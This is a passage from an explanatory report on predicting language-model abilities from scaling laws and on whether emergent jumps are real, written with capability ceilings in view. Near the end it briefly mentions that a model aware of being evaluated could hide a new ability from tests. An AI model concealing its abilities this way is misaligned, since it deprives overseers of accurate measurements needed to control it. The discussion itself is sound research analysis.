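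Bhagia and colleagues found a way to identify which forecasts to distrust before making a stopping decision, and it takes little compute. They measured how much the task loss varied from one to the next of the last ten checkpoints of a large ladder model. Benchmarks with noisier losses tended to have larger forecast errors (a correlation of 0.82 for the smaller target, from only ten benchmarks). A developer could run this check before the expensive run and drop the noisy benchmarks from its stopping rule.

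Choosing the intermediate loss is harder. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced the task loss with the ordinary loss on web text, the relative prediction error for the smaller target model fell from 16.9% to 1.4% on ARC Challenge but rose on several other benchmarks. They could tell which loss predicted better only because they already had the target models.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, used general text loss throughout. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three different datasets, and related the loss to the share of wrong answers with an exponential curve:

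error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ come from the fit. A fit to runs that together took a twentieth of the largest model's compute predicted that model's average error over 17 tasks to within 0.05% of its true value when the model was trained on the RedPajama dataset. The forecasts for the other two datasets were off by 0.14% and 2.9%.

The same method did badly on single tasks. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, the forecasts of the error rate were off by 26%, 80% and 82% for the three datasets. If the true error rate were 30%, an error of 80% would mean a forecast of 54% or 6%. The misses on different tasks evidently cancelled out in the average. This is encouraging for a ceiling on a broad index such as the ECI, although Gadre and colleagues tested nothing like it, but discouraging for a ceiling on one dangerous skill, where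 there is little to average over.

Even the prediction of the average depended heavily on one model. When Gadre and colleagues removed the largest model, which had used nearly nine tenths of the compute in the fit, the error on the 17-task average rose from 0.05% to 10.6%. They needed only about a tenth as much compute to predict loss as to predict scores, because even very small models have an informative loss, while their scores may be no better than guessing. They had also selected the 17 tasks from 46, keeping only those on which a model with 154 million parameters scored at least 10 points above chance.

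### Going straight from compute to the score

OpenAI took the direct route for GPT-4's coding ability. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast for HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula was

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is compute, α and k are constants, and the pass rate of a problem is the share of attempts that solve it. The logarithm makes the progress of weak models visible. A rise from 0.1% to 1% on a problem counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so a small model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts still contributes to the trend.

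OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by how hard smaller models had found them and registered its predictions before training finished. It published the result for the third-easiest group, where GPT-4 scored very close to the prediction, and said its predictions for four of the other groups were almost as accurate. On the easiest group, GPT-4 scored below the prediction.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, because the method needs every model in the fit to solve every problem at least once in a large number of attempts. A capability ceiling is mostly about such problems, which existing models can't solve and the next one might. The method also predicts the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is not the usual score. Someone who predicts this average exactly may still not know how many problems the model will solve. For example, two problems with pass rates of 100% and 1%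 have the same average logarithm as two problems with pass rates of 10% each, but the model passes about half of all attempts in the first case and a tenth in the second.

The report also describes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extending a trend line would have given the wrong prediction. The task comes from a contest for tests on which larger models do worse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model first sees solved examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost, and must then judge whether another bet was worth taking, given the odds. In the new case the outcome doesn't match the odds, such as when a person takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing a large sum and happens to win. The right answer is that the bet was a mistake, but a model that has learned from the examples to judge bets by their outcomes will approve of it. OpenAI's earlier models got worse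 at this task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecaster who extended the line would have predicted too low a score, and an error in that direction could let a model exceed a capability ceiling unexpectedly.

The most careful test of the direct route so far comes from a team at Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, proposed a law with only two constants per benchmark:

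−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy after a correction for guessing, so that 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect score. The law holds for a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, which was 20 in the main experiments. It produces an S-curve. For example, if ten times the compute halved the left side (an invented number), each tenfold increase would replace Q with its square root, so a Q of 50% would rise to 71%, then 84%, then 92%. Each tenfold cut would square Q, so 50% would fall to 25%, then 6%, then 0.4%.

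Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the law to runs of at most 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. The error averaged 2 points, ranging from half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. When they compared the methods on their own data, the direct law missed by 1.5 points on average, and two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the two-step method's larger error to the curve from loss to score, which magnifies any error in the loss forecast.

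Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy from model size and data in a single step, the average error rose from about 4 points to over 30. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies extrapolated over very different distances. The larger target of the model ladder used about 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model, compared with 6.7 times in Apple's experiments. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing from the fit, because such scores are noisy. So a direct law may be better for short extrapolations from models that already do reasonably well. A developer planning a model a thousand times larger than its test runs can't use the 2-point error from Apple's experiments as a safety margin.

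### How often scores follow a trend at all

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined all 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data, including those outside the selection of 17. They called a task predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking the exponential. Only 18 tasks (39%) met this definition. On some of the rest, scores got worse as the loss fell, or improved and then got worse. On others, scores were noisy or showed no trend. On the last group, which they call breakthrough tasks, scores stayed flat for a long time and then rose steeply.

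The 39% figure depends a good deal on this definition. A breakthrough task may follow a regular S-curve, the shape the two-step method is built to fit, and still count as unpredictable. Lourie and colleagues define it this way because an S-curve is difficult to extrapolate. The invented benchmark above shows how difficult this can be, since the small runs all scored 25%. Still, 39% is the share of tasks with one convenient kind of trend, and a better method might forecast some of the others.

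Their results on changes of setup are more worrying for predicting whether a model will exceed a ceiling. Ten of the tasks in the data of Gadre and colleagues also appeared in a later study by another group, which used several of the same training datasets but differed in other ways, including the architecture and the wording of the questions. Three of the ten showed a different pattern in the second study. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, went up and down in the first study but followed a clean trend in the second. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had a trend in the first study but not in the second, apparently because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses to show one.

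The relationship between loss and test scores also depends on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two datasets, C4 and RedPajama, by their scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models when the loss was measured on web text, but at a lower loss when it was measured on program code. A ranking of companies by their loss on OpenAI's code sample could likewise change if the loss were measured on another text.

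Krajewski and colleagues wrote their paper partly to rebut this criticism. In discussing limits, they effectively answer that scores become predictable only with a fixed data mixture and above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. Many of the 46 tasks were too hard for Gadre and colleagues' small models, and Lourie and colleagues compared studies with different setups. Apple's own check is consistent with this answer. When the team trained a second series of models on C4 alone, which has hardly any code or math, scores on code and math tasks fell to chance. On the eight benchmarks where these models did clearly better than chance, the law fitted as well as before.

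As a defense of the direct law this is convincing, but it doesn't help much with a ceiling. A developer learns where a task's threshold lies when a model crosses it, and a ceiling is often about abilities that no existing model has. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, show what happens below the threshold. A standard accuracy law, fitted to models with up to 10²² FLOP, predicted a GSM8K score 12 points too low for a model with 10²³ FLOP. The real score was 25.9%, so the forecast was only about half of it. (Giving the models part of the solution as a hint, so that even small ones score above zero, cut the median error over several tests and model families from 21 points to 4.3.)

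Lourie and colleagues don't think the problem is permanent. They compare it to training neural networks, which was once notoriously unreliable but became routine as people understood it better. For now, they advise everyone to check that a trend exists in their own setup before relying on it.

### Why multiple-choice scores come loose from the loss

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for where predictability is lost in the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into its accuracy. They studied five families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. At each step of the calculation, they measured how closely the result for each question rose with training compute across the models in a family.

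The calculation starts with the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could have written. This is close to what pretraining optimizes, and it tracks compute well. On ARC Challenge, its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Converting the logarithm back into a probability doesn't change the models' ranking, so the rank correlation with compute stays the same.

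Next, the calculation discards everything the model could have written except the answer options, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. This greatly weakens the correlation, leaving only about 40% of the questions with a correlation above 0.75. Finally, the option with the highest probability becomes the model's answer, which is either right or wrong, and this weakens the correlation further.

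Rescaling makes scores much harder to predict because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong answers. In an invented example with four options, a small model gives the correct option a probability of 4% and each wrong one 1%, with the remaining 93% spread over text that isn't among the options. After rescaling, the correct option has 57%, so the model gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 8%, but it gives 12% to one tempting wrong option and 2% to each of the others. After rescaling, the correct option has 33% and the tempting one 50%, so the larger model gets the question wrong even though it originally gave the correct option twice the probability that the small model did.

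This pattern is realistic. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together as compute grows, presumably because a better model also learns which wrong answers are plausible. But for the same probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude. They think these shifts don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer.

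Using a smoother scoring rule, such as the Brier score, doesn't fix this. The Brier score gives partial credit according to how close the probabilities are to the correct answer, and some researchers had hoped that such measures would make sudden jumps in ability disappear. It stayed slightly more closely linked to compute than accuracy did, but it is calculated from the rescaled probabilities, so it can't recover the information lost in rescaling.

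The obvious remedy is to forecast the wrong answers as well, but this has not yet produced better forecasts. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong option of every question, and leave open whether anyone can extrapolate such trends. Bhagia and colleagues had tried a simpler method, using a task loss that takes the incorrect options into account. The results were mixed on the two ARC benchmarks and a few others, and the relative error on MMLU rose from about 1% to about 20%.

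Multiple-choice benchmark scores can still be predictable. The correlations are for single questions, and a benchmark's total can change smoothly even when results on individual questions are erratic, as the model ladder's accurate MMLU forecasts show. The mechanism is also specific to multiple-choice tests, because a model that has to write a program or a proof has no short list of wrong options competing with the right one. Scores on those tests are hard to predict for a different reason, since small models usually score zero.

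### From loss to the price of a scientific paper

It is also possible to skip benchmarks and reason from the loss to an ability directly. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, explains and extends an argument of this kind by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu. Imagine a judge who reads a stream of text, one token at a time, and has to decide whether a human or a model wrote it. Each token shifts the odds a little. On average, the shift equals the model's reducible loss, which is L − E in the terms of the Chinchilla formula. If the judge decides once the odds are 10 to 1, the model survives for about

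T = s × ln 10 / (L − E)

tokens. The factor s is there because a human judge is slower than a perfect one. Halving the reducible loss doubles the survival time, and under the Chinchilla formula that takes about 100 times the compute.

Liu set s at 10 and assumed that GPT-4 had used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $10 million. By this formula, GPT-4 could pass for human over about 150 words. A scientific paper has about 4,000 words, 27 times as many, and a model would need about 2 billion times GPT-4's compute to pass for human over that length. At GPT-4's price per operation, that compute would cost 2 × 10¹⁶ dollars, or about 200 years of world GDP.

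The figure is extremely sensitive to s. Liu derives a range of 5 to 14 from an online game in which people guessed whether they were chatting with a human or a bot, but also cites an internal poll with a median of 53. Using 53 instead of 10 cuts the required compute by a factor of about 50,000 and the cost from 200 years of world GDP to around $400 billion. Because the exponent in the Chinchilla formula is so small, any error in the survival time produces a much larger error in the compute.

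Even with the right s, the calculation would have been weak evidence about when AI would do useful research. It estimates what it would take to succeed by one sufficient route, imitating scientists so well that no judge reading token by token could tell the model's papers from theirs. But a model can find a proof without writing like a mathematician, and a judge who immediately recognizes the model's style can still check that the proof is correct. Liu's calculation also assumes a plain model pretrained on lightly filtered text, with no further training. Liu therefore sensibly concluded that the first artificial general intelligence would almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT and would need something else, such as better data or a better architecture.

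Less than three years later, OpenAI had reported groundbreaking results in mathematics, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Liu's scaled-up GPT would have needed about 4 × 10³⁴. Suppose a government had taken the figure of 200 years of world GDP to mean that research by AI was far off, and had therefore set no ceiling. It would have overestimated the compute needed by a factor of hundreds of millions.

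## Sudden jumps in ability and whether they are artifacts of the metric

A score that stays at chance in every small run gives a forecaster nothing to extrapolate. If the score then rises sharply in the next larger model, the developer learns about the ability only after training that model. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how often this happens, and whether the jumps are real or come from how the tests are scored. If the scoring causes them, a developer can avoid surprises by choosing a better measure, but if abilities really appear suddenly, the developer needs a wide safety margin.

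### What counts as an emergent ability

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do, and most of the debate uses this definition. They argued that extrapolating the smaller models' scores is therefore not enough to predict such an ability. Plotted against compute, the score stays at the level of random guessing and then rises well above it.

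"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives the example of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, tested with a couple of solved problems in the prompt. Small GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. The 13-billion-parameter model, trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP, did clearly better. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at about 10²³ FLOP and 68 billion parameters.

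Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing even at their largest sizes, which were trained with up to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general kind as GPT-3, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it scored above chance. If a regulator had asked in 2020 whether scaling up GPT-3 would be enough to pass this test, an expert might well have said no.

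The threshold for the same ability can vary between models. Chinchilla scored well above chance on MMLU with a quarter of the parameters Gopher needed, and Wei and colleagues note that better data can lower a threshold. The published figures are also coarse. They list four- and five-digit addition as emerging in GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters, but the next smaller GPT-3 had 13 billion and used about a thirteenth of the compute. The threshold could lie anywhere between the two.

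In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that a model's general performance is predictable, but that its performance on a specific task "can sometimes emerge quite unpredictably and abruptly at scale". A company can therefore predict the loss well enough to justify paying for a large run and still not know what the model will be able to do. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) quotes this passage to dispute it.

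### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Their argument starts from the smooth loss curve. Suppose that within a family of models the loss per token falls steadily with the number of parameters N, for example as (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative. The probability that the model gives to the correct token is e^(−loss), so it rises steadily too. But many tests give credit only if every token of the answer is right. If the answer has n tokens, each is right with probability p, and the errors are independent, then

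chance of a fully correct answer = pⁿ.

For an answer of 20 tokens this gives the following results.

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens out of 20, on average | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The middle column falls steadily. The model only kept making fewer mistakes of the same kind, but the last column makes it look as though a missing ability suddenly appeared.

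A small test makes the jump look sharper. A model with an accuracy of 0.70 per token gets about one whole answer right in 1,250 attempts. On a test with 100 questions, it will score zero 92% of the time, which is the same score a model that can't do the task at all would get. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo add that researchers usually have only a few large models, so their charts contain few points in the range where the score is rising.

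Real errors are not independent, as they acknowledge. A model that fails to carry a digit may well get the next digit wrong too. The formula still reproduces the shape of the published curves, which is its purpose.

Taking logarithms gives −log(success) = n × (N/c)^α. This has the same form as the law that Krajewski and colleagues at Apple later fitted to benchmark scores, except that theirs uses compute instead of parameters. Where the argument holds, a developer can forecast the jump if its small models succeed often enough to measure their success rate.

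### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first tested the idea on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. When the team rescored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts the token additions, deletions and replacements needed to correct an answer, performance improved steadily with size. When the team generated many more test problems, every model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, consistent with pⁿ.

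With only four models, the largest 26 times the size of the next, almost any rising curve would look steady. The small models' successes are better evidence that the ability wasn't emergent under Wei and colleagues' definition, because they show that those models already had it to a slight degree.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also looked for jumps in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors. It used an emergence score, roughly the total change in performance across a model family divided by the typical change from one model to the next. At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench showed possible jumps. In a list that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact string match, which requires the whole answer to be right, or multiple choice grade, which gives full credit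 if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise.

The 92% would be less striking if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics anyway. So it matters that the team also changed the metric while keeping the task and the models the same. On tasks where LaMDA had jumped under multiple choice grade, the jump disappeared under the smoother Brier score. They also warn that with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, some will show a jump by luck. (They put the number at about a million, but the figures they give multiply to about 88,000.)

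Finally, they produced jumps on purpose by changing the metric. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen limit, larger networks seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters showed the same pattern when they were given credit only for classifying every character in a sequence correctly.

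These image experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the jumps in language models. The paper explicitly leaves open that language models may have emergent abilities. In an article by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, Schaeffer went a little further and suggested that people could perhaps set aside this particular worry about AI. Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

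### Why a smooth measure may not be enough

Capability ceilings mostly concern whole tasks, such as breaking into a server. Suppose an attack takes 100 steps and fails if any step is wrong. An AI system that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 0.6% of attempts. At 98% it succeeds in 13%, and at 99% in 37%. If the ceiling is a 50% success rate, the system crosses it at 99.3% per step. Accuracy per step improves steadily, but the jump in successful attacks is also real, because an attack that gets most steps right still fails to break in.

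Knowing the accuracy per step helps a forecaster, but the estimate has to be very precise. If the forecaster estimates 98.5% and the true figure is 99.5%, they will predict that 22% of 100-step attacks succeed, when 61% will. A real system can also notice a failed step and try again, so the formula may underestimate its success rate. To predict that rate, the forecaster would also need to know how often the system recovers.

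The forecaster also needs to have the smooth measure before the jump. Token edit distance works for addition because the forecaster knows the correct answer and can count the wrong digits. An open problem has no known proof to compare with a model's attempt, and a valid attempt may not resemble the proof a mathematician would have written.

Wei and colleagues had already tried a smooth measure, the probability that models gave to the correct answers, on six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench. It rose even among small models whose scores were still at chance, but they couldn't tell from this at what scale the scores would start to rise. A developer could see that models were improving on such a task without knowing how much more they had to improve before their scores rose.

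Even the Brier score, which had made LaMDA's jumps disappear, tracked compute only slightly better than accuracy did in Schaeffer's multiple-choice study of 2024.

The explanation for jumps on multiple-choice tests is also incomplete. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives its general form, in which a hidden score rises gradually with scale and the test records only whether that score has passed a threshold. This can explain why a model's answer to one question switches from wrong to right. But a benchmark has hundreds or thousands of questions, and if the answers switch at different scales, the average score rises gradually. The average jumps only if many answers switch at about the same scale, and the threshold doesn't explain why they would.

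### Jumps that remain under smooth measures

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found a case where they do. The team, from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested each one on 12 benchmarks.

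On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and in Chinese), all three models stayed at the guessing level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Du and colleagues suspect that these four are harder. Question format doesn't seem to explain the difference, because scores on RACE, a reading test that also uses multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples, improved from the start.

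They then replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with two smooth measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the turning point remained. The Brier score improved a little before that point, but they explain that it can improve without the model learning any answers. For a question with four options, the score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. A model that can't tell which option is right scores 0.75 if it gives each one 25%, but averages 1.5 if it puts 100% on an option picked at random. It can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by spreading its probability evenly. This weakens the LaMDA test, because a smoothly improving Brier score may partly reflect small models learning to spread their probabilities more evenly.

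Du and colleagues didn't apply smooth measures to GSM8K, where only an exact final answer earns credit, so the turning point there could still come from the metric. The scores climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2, so a developer who was testing checkpoints would have some time to react, which a vertical jump would not allow.

Du and colleagues therefore propose a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. If η is the loss at the turning point, the score above chance is zero when L is above η, and rises as L falls below it. For a fixed amount of training text, this gives the model size at which the ability appears:

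N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would still have, and N₀ and α come from the scaling law. If α is 0.34, as in the Chinchilla formula, a forecaster who overestimates the gap between η and L∞ by a tenth will expect the ability to appear in a model about a quarter smaller than the one in which it does. If the forecaster underestimates the gap, the ability will appear in a smaller model than expected.

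Some jumps may have a cause inside the model. The classic case is grokking, in which a small network memorizes its training examples and only much later, sometimes suddenly, learns the rule that lets it solve new ones. Du and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in language models. A model that is far from memorizing its whole training text may already have fitted one part of it, such as addition, well enough for this to happen there.

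Induction heads are another candidate. These components find an earlier appearance of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported that induction heads form during a short stretch early in training, when models also get much better at using the earlier text in a prompt.

This matters beyond one component, because nearly all the tests that Wei and colleagues collected rely on solved examples in the prompt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Lu and colleagues, who concluded that the supposedly emergent abilities come from learning from the prompt, memory and knowledge of language combined. If they are right, many apparent new abilities are one ability showing up in many tests. That would simplify the scientific explanation, but a developer could still see many scores rise together.

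More recent work mostly holds that the choice of metric explains some sudden jumps but not all. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, which exact-match scoring can't explain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, reaches the same conclusion, citing sharp changes within single training runs, in the losses on individual examples and in the models' internal representations. It is still unclear which changes in behavior reflect a change in the mechanism inside the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends checking whether a claimed jump still appears with a different metric, with a different prompt and within subsets of the questions, and whether anyone can find a mechanism for it.

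Nearly all of this evidence concerns pretrained models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, extends the idea of emergence to reasoning models, which reinforcement learning may shift from following procedures to planning a strategy. A pretraining loss curve wouldn't show a shift that happens during post-training.

### Runs that differ only in the random seed

Charts of emergence usually show one training run at each model size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

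In their main experiment, small models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. The team trained 200 models at each size. At many sizes, some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, others failed, and few were in between. By picking different seeds, the team could draw a chart in which the ability improved steadily with size or one in which it jumped.

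As the models grew, the share of runs that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A chart with one run per size will usually show the most common result, so the jump it shows is partly due to having so few runs. There was also a real threshold, at three layers or two attention heads, below which essentially no model succeeded. The size at which most models succeeded was well above this threshold.

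The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous metric, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, so the clusters were not an artifact of scoring.

Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so to study MMLU scores, researchers took a small one, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and randomly reinitialized its last attention layer and output layer. They then trained it further on mixtures of news and exam questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most models scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, one cluster stayed near 0% and another reached 25% or more. With over 20%, all 80 scored around the guessing level or above it. A model three times as large reliably reached that level with the 10% mixture. The models also formed clusters when measured by their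 loss on the correct answers, including some clusters that weren't visible in accuracy.

In a third experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit both the correct English rule and a simpler rule that fails on complex sentences. With one mixture of training text, most three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had thoroughly learned the wrong rule.

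The ordinary training loss, in contrast, varied little from seed to seed and formed a single smooth cluster. Two runs can therefore follow the same recipe, reach about the same loss and still differ in whether they have a particular ability. Even a perfect forecast of the loss would give the developer only a probability that the model will have that ability.

It is uncertain how much this matters for large models. The models tested were tiny, and the MMLU experiment was largely about learning to answer in the right format. In most of the experiments, larger models succeeded more reliably, so chance may play the largest role near the threshold. But a model close to a ceiling may be near that threshold for some abilities.

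The results give a reason to distrust a short series of failures. Suppose a developer trains one model at each of three sizes, and the chances of acquiring a dangerous ability at those sizes are 10%, 20% and 30% (invented numbers). There is about a 50% chance that all three models will lack it. The developer might then conclude that the ability is far off, even if the planned large model has an 80% chance of acquiring it.

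### Whether anyone could have named the point in advance

Keeping to a capability ceiling depends more on predicting where a model will cross it than on whether ability improves smoothly, which is what the dispute over metrics is mostly about. A developer can keep to the ceiling despite a sudden jump if it knows at what loss or model size the jump will come. Smooth improvement doesn't help if nobody knows how much of it would make the model dangerous.

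The turning point that Du and colleagues found was fairly abrupt, but all three of their models began to improve on MMLU at the same loss. A developer could therefore have used the 1.5-billion-parameter model alone to predict the loss at which the 32-billion-parameter model would start to improve. The length of training mattered, though. The team also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and these stayed close to chance on all four of the harder benchmarks.

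This approach stops working at the frontier, because small models can't reach a low enough loss. In the Chinchilla formula with its original constants, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can't get below a loss of about 2.00, however much text it trains on, and Chinchilla itself has a loss of 1.94. A turning point between those values would not appear in the small model. Other teams also can't use the figure of 2.2 as a limit for their models, because it depends on the training text and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used. They add that further turning points aren't guaranteed to exist at larger scales.

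Pachocki expects that they do, and matches OpenAI's models to the abilities that came with them. The list starts with GPT-3.5, which brought fluent conversation and became the basis of the first ChatGPT (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*). The model at 0.76 brought new mathematics. Pachocki can't name any abilities for the range from 0.68 to 0.70, and adds that "we may not be testing for them today".

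The list records what OpenAI noticed after training each model. It doesn't establish that lower loss alone produced the abilities, because post-training improved over the same years. Ivanov found that open models with the same base-model loss kept getting better, so a model with a loss of 0.76 and the post-training methods of 2023 might not have produced any new mathematics. OpenAI also trained only a few models in this range, so the abilities may have become possible at a somewhat higher loss than when the company first saw them.

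Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted this matching. The remark describes the state of forecasting fairly well, though it is hard to prove because someone may have made a lucky guess. OpenAI successfully forecast GPT-4's coding scores, but only on problems that its smaller models could already sometimes solve. There is no comparable forecast for new mathematics, and Pachocki offers none for what comes next.

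A ceiling on the loss has the advantage of not needing such a forecast. A developer can agree to stop at 0.70 without knowing which abilities would appear at 0.69, and loss is the quantity it can predict best. But the number is hard to choose. Without knowing which abilities appear at which loss, nobody can show that 0.70 is safer than 0.72 or that 0.68 would be too dangerous. The range is also narrow. At the rate OpenAI's losses fell during 2026, its models would go from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks.

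A ceiling on benchmark scores can cover only abilities that someone has thought to test. Better testing after each run may not fully make up for this, because a model that can detect when it is being evaluated could hide a new ability even from a test designed to find it. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects models in this range to become more aware of when people are evaluating them.

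## Finding early signs in small models that still fail the test

On the invented S-curve, a run with a hundredth of Chinchilla's compute reaches a loss of about 2.18 and scores about 0.001 percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing. On a benchmark with 1,000 questions, luck alone typically moves the score by about 1.4 points, so testers couldn't detect that improvement. They would need about 2 billion questions to make the effect of luck as small as the improvement. Testers therefore couldn't tell from the small run's accuracy that Chinchilla would score 76%.

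Small models may still be improving in ways that accuracy doesn't show. Researchers have looked for this improvement by counting very rare successes, training small models on the task itself, and measuring how well they follow an expert's solution.

### Counting rare successes

Lucky guesses hide small improvements on a multiple-choice test, but a model will almost never write a working program by luck. Even a success rate of 1 in 100,000 is therefore informative, if the model makes enough attempts to measure it. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed PassUntil, a method for measuring such low rates. A model keeps answering the same question, and a program checks each answer, until r answers are correct. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. The researchers set r at 1 or 2 and stopped after about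 100,000 attempts if the model still hadn't succeeded.

If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance reaches 95% after about 3/p attempts, or about 3,000 attempts for a success rate of 1 in 1,000. 100,000 attempts are therefore enough to reliably detect success rates down to about 1 in 33,000.

Stopping at the first success also biases the estimate upward. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the average estimate is about 7 in 1,000, because a lucky early success gives a very high estimate. Waiting for ten successes cuts the bias to about 11% but takes ten times as many attempts on average.

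Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code mixed with general text. They assumed that the success rate on a question follows e^(−cN^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants. Using models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they fitted a separate curve to each question, also using the loss on the correct answer where successes were too rare. They then predicted the success rate of the 2.4-billion-parameter model.

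| Test | Training text | Predicted success rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | Code | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | Mixed | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Date Understanding (calendar questions) | Mixed | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis) | Mixed | 0.31% | 0.26% |

These are good forecasts of abilities that an ordinary test would hardly detect, and Emoji Movie is a standard example of an emergent ability. But the target model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. Fitting separate curves also made the forecasts more accurate. When Hu and colleagues fitted one curve to the average success rate instead, their two HumanEval forecasts were 9% and 21% too high.

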